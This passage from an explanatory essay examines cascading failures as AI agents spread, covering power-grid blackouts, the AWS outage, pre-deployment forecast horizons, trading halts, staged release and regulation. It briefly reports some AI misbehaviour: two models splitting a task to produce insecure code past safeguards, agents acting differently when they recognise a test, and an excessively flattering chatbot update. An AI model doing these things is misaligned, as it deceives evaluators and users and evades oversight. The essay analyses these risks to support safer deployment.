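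The dispute matters most when someone changes the grid, because both explanations fit the past frequencies of blackouts but can give different forecasts for an upgraded grid. In simulations by Dobson and colleagues, an upgrade that at first made blackouts rarer could eventually make large ones more frequent, because demand grew to use the new capacity. If city sizes explain the frequencies instead, there is no particular reason to expect this.

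### What the single-failure rule misses

Grid operators try to ensure that the loss of any one component doesn't overload the rest. They call this the N-1 rule, where N is the number of components in the grid. The four-line city meets the rule at a demand of 297 MW, because any three of its lines can carry 99 MW each. But of the six possible pairs of lines, A and B are the only pair that can fail without overloading the other two. If A and C fail, B and D have to carry 148.5 MW each, B trips, and D can't carry 297 MW alone.

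Checking every combination of failures soon becomes impractical. A grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. According to Dobson and colleagues, engineers analyse the first few likely failures rather than long cascades. The blackouts that still occur tend to involve unusual combinations because designers have already dealt with the likely ones.

The rule works best when failures are independent. If two lines each fail independently on one day in 1,000, they fail on the same day only once in a million days. But if both have the same badly set switch, which trips them together on one day in 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often. Copies of one AI agent at many power stations could link failures in the same way.

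### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. The voltage was too high, which tends to happen when lines carry little power. The lines were not overloaded, unlike those in the four-line city.

Operators control voltage through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. The timeline comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

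| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate twice, for a few minutes each time. Operators calm the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb. Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW of generation. |
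| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip (727 MW). |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces trip (928 MW). |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses. |

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when they produced less, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. This tripped other plants, which then absorbed nothing, and the voltage rose further. Operators could have lowered it with shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but they had to connect these by hand, and the collapse took less than 90 seconds. Automatic defences disconnected customers as intended, but these defences were designed mainly for a shortage of generation.

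Some of the missing information was about faults at individual plants. Protective switches at many plants tripped too early, and several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had planned the day assuming that every plant met its obligations. Inspectors could have found these faults by testing one plant at a time.

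Red Eléctrica's report emphasises the plants' failings, but ENTSO-E's panel also points to interactions among parts that were operating within the rules. The rules allowed the wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power as they did, and the measures against the oscillations followed an agreed procedure. Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, while some plants had to stay connected only up to that level.

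At least part of this danger was known. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that Red Eléctrica had identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. It concludes that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Engineers can foresee a mechanism before it has caused a blackout, even though ENTSO-E calls this event the first of its kind in Europe.

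Predicting the minute of the collapse would have required knowing the exact state of the grid. Operators couldn't see what most rooftop solar panels were doing, and Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that investigators had too few fast measurements to fully reconstruct the oscillations even afterwards. Preventing the collapse required much less information, since the panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade whichever transformer tripped first.

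An analyst with the schedule of power plants could also have seen that 28 April was riskier than usual, though not that a blackout would happen that day. According to EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, one generator became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it. The number of scheduled plants that could control voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025.

ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called the event "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026). Carreras and colleagues had already criticised the press for using that phrase about blackouts, because blackouts follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme ones should be expected occasionally. This exact combination may never recur, but UKERC cites an average of one or two major outages a year worldwide.

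### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, computers could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to two automated components that interfered with each other.

Computers look up DynamoDB in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns names into numerical addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan of the addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, independently put the plans into effect. The failure took five steps:

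1. A slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then met unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A fast Enactor applied one of these and started deleting old plans.
4. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. The fast Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the service disappeared.

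The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS runs three Enactors so that the system survives the loss of one, following the same reasoning as the N-1 rule. This did not help here because both Enactors involved were working.

AWS had not known about the defect, but someone could have found it without knowing when the delays would occur. In a simplified version of the system, the slow Enactor only checks and writes, while the fast one checks, writes and cleans up. These five steps can happen in ten different orders, and in two of them the clean-up deletes the plan in use. The real system has many more steps, but software tools can search through the possible orders in a design. Amazon's engineers have used such tools on some of their systems since 2011. The tools can only find errors in the design as engineers describe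 it, so they would have missed this defect if the description had left out the clean-up.

Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted almost twelve hours more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to re-register them all at once, each registration expired before it finished, and the system added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited new requests and restarted parts of the system.

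Later, new virtual servers came online before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks alternately failed and passed, removing working capacity from service. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removal.

These later stages depended on how components behave under a heavy backlog, which testing each one under normal conditions would not show. AWS says it is adding tests of its servers' recovery process. Such tests can reveal that a backlog makes itself worse, without anyone having to forecast when one will occur. The system's exact state mainly affected when the fault occurred, since the fault required an unusual delay at a specific moment.

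### What AI agents do in 2026

Both events involved conventional automation with fixed rules. On power grids, AI still mostly advises people. The consultancy Verdantix finds in *Market Insight* that the use of AI is growing quickly in forecasting and planning, but that security, regulatory and operational risks still limit its use in autonomous real-time control.

Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM, a large US grid operator, and the utility Duke Energy use AI for parts of the process of connecting new power plants. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for similar studies (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). Mistakes in this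 work can be expensive, but people normally have time to catch them before they affect the flow of power.

Tools for the control room are closer to live operation. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by the software vendor OATI, describes a system that shows operators which outages affect a given connection. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time. A guest presentation at ERCOT, *A Roadmap toward Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (2025), proposed agents that run established grid software under human guidance. Argonne National Laboratory has tested such a system, GridMind, with several language models. It produced correct results with them, but the tests used standard simulated grids, and GridMind supports human operators instead of replacing them.

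Cloud companies have automated more. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, within limits that its operators set. AWS announced an agent in December 2025 that investigates outages and proposes fixes, but leaves engineers to apply them.

Even where people approve every action, the agents' advice may not be independent. If operators of neighbouring grids consult the same model, they may make the same mistake at the same time. Poor records could also prevent people from learning from such a mistake. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could work out afterwards which information an AI system had used, or how and why it had acted. Investigators took almost eleven months to publish their final report on the Iberian blackout, even though the equipment involved followed fixed rules.

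### When many agents share one grid

GridMind's tests measured whether one system gives correct answers, not what happens when many owners' agents act on the same grid. *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (2011), by Sarvapali Ramchurn and colleagues, comes closer to that situation. It simulated British homes in which simple software agents scheduled appliances. Without coordination, agents that all look for cheap electricity can move their demand to the same hours and create new peaks. When the agents adapted their schedules gradually to prices, peak household demand fell by up to 17 per cent. The travellers in the road example also settled down when they reacted less strongly.

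A new peak can start a cascade. Suppose line A in the four-line city has already failed and demand is 297 MW, which the other three lines can barely carry. Sixty agents each control a battery that charges at 0.25 MW. One battery adds less than 0.1 MW to each line, so testing a single agent would reveal no problem. But if all sixty agents respond to the same price and start charging together, demand rises to 312 MW, which overloads the other lines, and the city loses power. The grid operator could foresee this danger if it knew how many agents use the same rule, and could remove it by making the agents start charging at different times.

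*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a 2025 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a much larger, openly fictional cascade in July 2028. A bug disables a large cloud provider, and its customers' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. The other providers' agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out. Companies then switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at power utilities impose rolling blackouts.

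The essay warns of cascades that "nobody could predict", yet it describes one step by step. It can't give the probability that every step would happen. Utilities would first have to give agents far more control than agents have now. The rush for servers, another step, is easier to imagine because AWS has had a similar failure, when its own servers all tried to re-register at once and overwhelmed its management system. A cloud provider could already simulate the sudden arrival of a rival's customers, using the agents those customers actually run.

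## What can a risk assessment before deployment establish?

Before the furniture company releases its fifty purchasing agents, its analyst has to write down how they might affect the company and the market. Some of her statements would hold even if the market were completely unpredictable, while others could be out of date within days. The examples below use invented numbers.

| Statement | What supports it | Does it survive a short forecast horizon? |
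|---|---|---|
| "The agents will never spend more than €2 million in a month." | The payment system rejects larger orders. | Yes |
| "The agents almost never break the purchasing rules." | 1,000 test negotiations | Yes, while conditions resemble the tests |
| "There is a 3 per cent chance that prices rise by over 25 per cent this year." | 1,000 simulated markets with other firms' agents | Yes, if the simulation is realistic and the market's statistics stay the same |
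| "Supplier B will still be in business in October." | A forecast of the course of events | No, if October lies beyond the horizon |

Firms can enforce many bounds besides a budget. A companion report in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists permissions that cover only one task, caps on how far one failure can spread, and limits on how many agents run at once. Someone still has to check that a bound works, because a limit can be disconnected, as Knight Capital's was.

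Limits on each firm's agents can also do little to limit their combined effect. Suppose forty firms each cap their agents' spending on cardboard at €2 million a month, in a market with monthly sales of €50 million. Together the caps allow €80 million a month, so they wouldn't stop the agents from trying to buy all the cardboard on sale.

Test results for individual agents may not hold when several agents work together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Erik Jones and colleagues tried to get AI models to produce code with security holes. Single models succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, combined with a weaker model whose safeguards were disabled, succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The capable model did the difficult parts that looked harmless and the weaker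 one did the rest, so tests of either model alone would have missed the risk.

Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. This is less true than it was in early 2025, since researchers now test teams of agents and Microsoft has tested a network of them. But the furniture company's agents will mostly meet other firms' agents. Hammond and colleagues say such encounters are hard to test because test tasks may not resemble real use, researchers don't yet know which chains of events to look for, and rival developers would have to cooperate despite their trade secrets. They suggest that governments could arrange joint tests.

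### Measuring the horizon before release

The analyst can estimate how soon her forecasts will expire. Suppose the harm that worries her is an unexpected price rise of more than 10 per cent, which would wipe out the profit on the company's cheapest chairs. She could proceed as follows:

1. Build a simulated market with her fifty agents, realistic versions of the rivals' and suppliers' agents, and last year's customer orders.
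2. Copy the market, change the opening prices in the copy by 1 per cent, and run both.
3. Record the gap between the two average prices every day, and repeat this with 200 pairs of markets.
4. Find the day on which the typical gap reaches 10 per cent. This is the horizon for the harm in question.
5. Repeat everything with smaller initial changes.
6. Schedule reviews at intervals shorter than the horizon.

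Shimao and colleagues measured the divergence of their committees in much the same way. The table gives two possible sets of results for the cardboard market, again with invented numbers.

| Initial price gap | Days to a 10% gap, ordinary chaos | Days to a 10% gap, strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 14 |
| 0.01% | 30 | 15 |

If the analyst knows real prices only to within 1 per cent, her horizon is 10 days in both cases. She can use the other rows to judge whether better data would be worth paying for, which is much more likely in the first case.

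A review is useful only if it leaves time to act. Suppose the company needs one day to collect fresh data and two days to withdraw the agents. With a horizon of 10 days, the reviews can be at most 7 days apart. But 10 days is typical, and some pairs will separate sooner. If a tenth of them do so within 6 days, a cautious analyst would review every 3 days. At each review, the analyst makes a new forecast from current prices.

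Besides measuring how fast simulated markets separate, the analyst has to count how often the harm occurs, because two markets can differ a lot while both work well, or stay similar while both crash in the same way. If prices rise by over 25 per cent in 30 of 1,000 runs, the estimated chance of such a rise is 3 per cent, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way.

This probability can remain valid for more than 10 days because it doesn't depend on predicting the market's exact course. It is no longer valid once the conditions behind it change, for example when a supplier installs a new model or agents place a larger share of orders than in the simulation. The assessment should list these changes and require a new review as soon as one happens.

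### Where the procedure fails

The analyst doesn't know what the rivals' agents are like, but she can try several guesses. If these give horizons of 4, 10 and 25 days, planning for 4 is sensible, but the real horizon could still be 2 days.

If her simulation leaves out the fastest reactions between agents, the estimated horizon may also be too long, as with AI weather models. She therefore has more reason to be cautious if the estimate is short than to be confident if it is long.

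A test can also miss rare jumps. Two copies may stay identical for weeks until an agent reaches a cut-off in only one of them. If this happens in one pair out of 1,000, a test of 200 pairs has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. Because of such jumps, measuring the time to a 10 per cent gap directly is safer than calculating it from the growth rate in the first few days.

Running a simulation more times doesn't help if it covers the wrong conditions, such as a calm market in which few orders come from agents. Agents that recognise the simulation as a test may also behave differently in it than they would after deployment.

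### Steering with a one-day forecast

Keeping a system in a desired state requires much less foresight than predicting what it would do if left alone. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 °C without a weather forecast because it uses feedback, which means it measures the temperature and corrects small errors before they grow.

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that feedback can stabilise even a chaotic system with very small corrections. Such a system typically has many regular paths that it would follow forever if undisturbed, but they are unstable, so it never stays on one for long. Their method is to choose one of these paths, wait until the system comes close to it, and then slightly adjust a setting at every step to push the system back towards it.

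In the road example with 300 travellers, traffic would stay at the equilibrium, with 70 per cent on the wide road, if it ever got there exactly. But the travellers overreact, so a deviation of 1 percentage point becomes one of 2.15 points in the opposite direction a day later. Suppose the city can bill the users of one road at the end of each day, and travellers treat a bill as extra minutes of travel. A bill worth about 2 minutes for each percentage point of deviation cancels the overreaction. When the wide road is too full, the city has to bill the users of the narrow road, because otherwise too many travellers would switch to it.

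If traffic splits evenly on the first day, the share on the wide road first comes within 2 points of the equilibrium on day 19, when it is about 68 per cent. Without a bill, it would be 74 per cent the next day and 62 per cent the day after. If the city bills the users of the wide road for 3.6 minutes on day 19, the share is 70.0 per cent on day 20. Later bills amount to a few seconds unless something disturbs the traffic. The city has to know each day's traffic and how travellers will react the next day, but it does not need to forecast traffic further ahead.

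The method also works on real objects. Later in 1990, William Ditto and colleagues used it to control the chaotic swaying of a metal ribbon in a magnetic field. They had no equations for the ribbon's motion, so they worked out its reactions from measurements.

A correction based on outdated information can increase the deviation it was meant to reduce. If the city based each bill on the previous day's traffic, deviations would almost triple each day, growing faster than they would with no bills. Control also fails when events happen too fast for it to respond, as they did in the Iberian blackout.

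Shimao and colleagues suggest applying control of chaos to committees of language models. So far they have only shown that shorter memories slow the divergence, and nobody knows whether small corrections could keep a committee stable. A simpler approach is to make agents react less strongly. For example, letting each purchasing agent move at most 5 per cent of its orders to a new supplier per day would work much like lowering the learning rate in the road example.

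### When trading halts help and when they hurt

A trading halt is a crude form of feedback that needs a rule for when to stop but no forecast of a crash. In the flash crash of 2010, prices began to recover shortly after a five-second pause. In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on four days, and US exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes each time. The index did not reach the next threshold, 13 per cent, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody could rerun those days without the halts and the exchanges were judging their own rules.

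Trading halts worked much worse in China. From January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in its main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Once prices had fallen by 5 per cent, investors who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry, because a further fall of 2 percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are 6 percentage points apart, and only a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day.

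Economists call this rush to sell the magnet effect. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues modelled it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Prices in their model become more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes them more likely to reach it. The Lucas critique therefore applies here too, because a regulator who estimates the frequency of halts from data collected before the rule existed will underestimate it.

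Trading halts can also spread problems from one market to another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 automatic halts on 471 shares and funds. While a share was halted, traders couldn't easily work out the value of a fund that held it, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

According to Seers, the Bank of England is considering circuit breakers or "kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across the market if AI goes wrong. A halt gives people time to find a fault or bring in buyers. If nobody uses that time, identical agents may start selling again when trading resumes. Switching off only the agents is also risky, because they may be placing most of the buy orders.

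The Bank of England could study such problems in a system-wide exercise, which examines how financial firms affect each other. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI turmoil is one option for the next exercise, though the Bank had not decided by October.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release limits the damage from whatever the assessment missed. The furniture company could start with two agents, then use ten, and continue to fifty only if nothing goes wrong. How useful this is depends on how many agents each step adds and how long it lasts.

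In the road example, a city that added a few travellers at a time could notice the traffic recovering more slowly and stop in time. If it added many at once, it would get no warning. Each step also has to last long enough for the city to see how slowly the traffic recovers. With 188 travellers, a disturbance takes about four weeks to halve, so a one-week trial would be too short.

A trial can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, so the trial did not reveal the problem. The rollback worked because OpenAI could restore the earlier version on its own servers.

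Withdrawing a product doesn't always undo its effects. At Knight Capital, removing the new code made the losses worse. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike has since started releasing such updates in stages.

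Singapore AISI cites several proposals for reversing agents' actions, in addition to stopping the agents. One, from Google Cloud, is to group an agent's actions so that its owner can reverse them together. That could work for database changes or unshipped orders, but it can't reverse other firms' reactions. Hammond and colleagues write that developers may be unable to control open-source agents after release, since anyone can keep a copy.

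### What current rules ask about interacting agents

The EU AI Act's clearest duty applies after deployment. *Article 72* requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them in use, including by analysing their interaction with other AI systems "where relevant". *Recital 155* also mentions interaction with other devices and software. This fits the evidence that many interactions are hard to foresee. But the high-risk category covers only certain uses. It includes AI used as a safety component in an electricity grid, and generally excludes agents that buy cardboard or trade shares.

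Separate duties apply to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* names collusion, poor coordination and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of risk. But it requires every signatory to assess four specific risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer has to examine market instability only if its own search for other large-scale risks identifies it.

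The Code includes parts of a horizon-based approach. Developers must state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold, and update their report if one of these conditions occurs or if the model's use changes materially. They must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty. For their most capable models, they must normally update the report at least every six months. These regular updates may be enough for slow changes in a model's abilities, but on their own they don't protect against an effect with a horizon of 10 days. The Code also requires continuous monitoring, so a developer could catch such an effect earlier if it knew what to measure.

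The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that calls for explicit decisions on whether to deploy a system. It launched a separate initiative on agents in February 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST says the initiative will produce voluntary guidelines and research into secure interactions between agents. Secure identities would help an investigator find out which agent placed an order, but they wouldn't stop fifty properly identified agents from placing the same order at once.

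The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by independent experts, warns that errors can spread and grow as agents interact. It offers no rule for dealing with this because it makes no specific policy recommendations (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*). According to TechInformed, the report describes a shift towards developers' own safety frameworks, which rely on "if-then" commitments. Typically, a developer promises to add certain safeguards before releasing a model if it reaches a certain level of hacking ability.

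Such commitments need a threshold that someone can measure in advance. That threshold is easier to set for the abilities of a single model than for effects that depend on how many firms use the model. A developer could use another trigger, such as the share of a market's orders that come from its model, but would need data from its customers to measure that share.

Singapore AISI's companion report goes furthest in addressing how agents interact. It treats the stability of groups of agents as a separate principle and tells firms to test agents together even if each has passed its own tests. It acknowledges that testing before deployment is not enough to predict how agents will behave in use. But the report is a guide to emerging practice, not a law, and it describes its findings as exploratory. None of these rules and frameworks calls for an estimate of a forecast horizon.

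### Wait for proof, or release and learn?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. If the furniture company regrets using agents after a month, it can return to human buyers, but after five years it may no longer employ any.

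One response is to delay deployment until developers can show that agents are safe. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Supporters of delay say that a failed experiment can affect people who never agreed to take part, such as a supplier's workers. Delay also gives researchers time to build better simulations and governments time to arrange joint tests, which would remove some of the ignorance about agents' effects.

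The other response is to release agents in small steps and learn from the results, which OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". Its supporters argue that some effects appear only when many agents are in use, so waiting would not reveal them. If some of the uncertainty is intrinsic, requiring proof of every consequence amounts to a permanent ban. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily.

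A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a deployment has a 90 per cent chance of bringing €10 million in benefits and doing no harm, and a 10 per cent chance of causing €60 million in damage. Waiting a year costs a tenth of the benefits. Deploying on a small scale first reveals any harm after €3 million of damage.

| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
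| Release everywhere now | €3.0 million |
| Wait, if research can reveal the harm | €8.1 million |
| Wait, then release everywhere, if research reveals nothing | €2.1 million |
| Release in steps, if the harm can be stopped | €8.7 million |
| Release in steps, if the harm can't be stopped | €3.0 million |

Deploying in steps is slightly better than waiting if people can stop the harm in time. If they can't, waiting is much better, provided that research can reveal the harm. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point in 1974, using the example of building on wild land. When a decision is irreversible and better information will come later, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

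The case for delay is strongest when the possible harm is both irreversible and very large. Proceeding in small steps doesn't make such harm acceptable if each step carries its own risk. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a hundred steps is 63 per cent. An average over good and bad outcomes also means little to people who would not survive the bad one. The Code's safety chapter lists irreversibility among the features that make a risk more serious, and it applies the precautionary principle where scientists lack the data for a complete assessment.

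Supporters of release can answer that delay may do irreversible harm too, for instance if a medical agent would have saved lives in the meantime. A developer that waits also can't make its rivals wait. And few deployments could cause a catastrophe, so a rule designed for those few would needlessly block many useful ones. These replies are persuasive for purchasing agents with tight limits, but much weaker for agents that could damage a power grid faster than operators can respond. Before releasing an agent that could do such damage, a developer should have to show that an enforced bound rules out the worst outcome, which it can do without predicting the agent's other effects.

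Even for purchasing agents, people may disagree about which steps are reversible. The furniture company could withdraw its agents in two days, but nobody could reopen supplier B's mill that quickly. The company could limit how much business its agents take away from any one supplier each month, which would give B time to adjust. But unless the rivals adopt the same limit, their agents could still take away enough business to close the mill.
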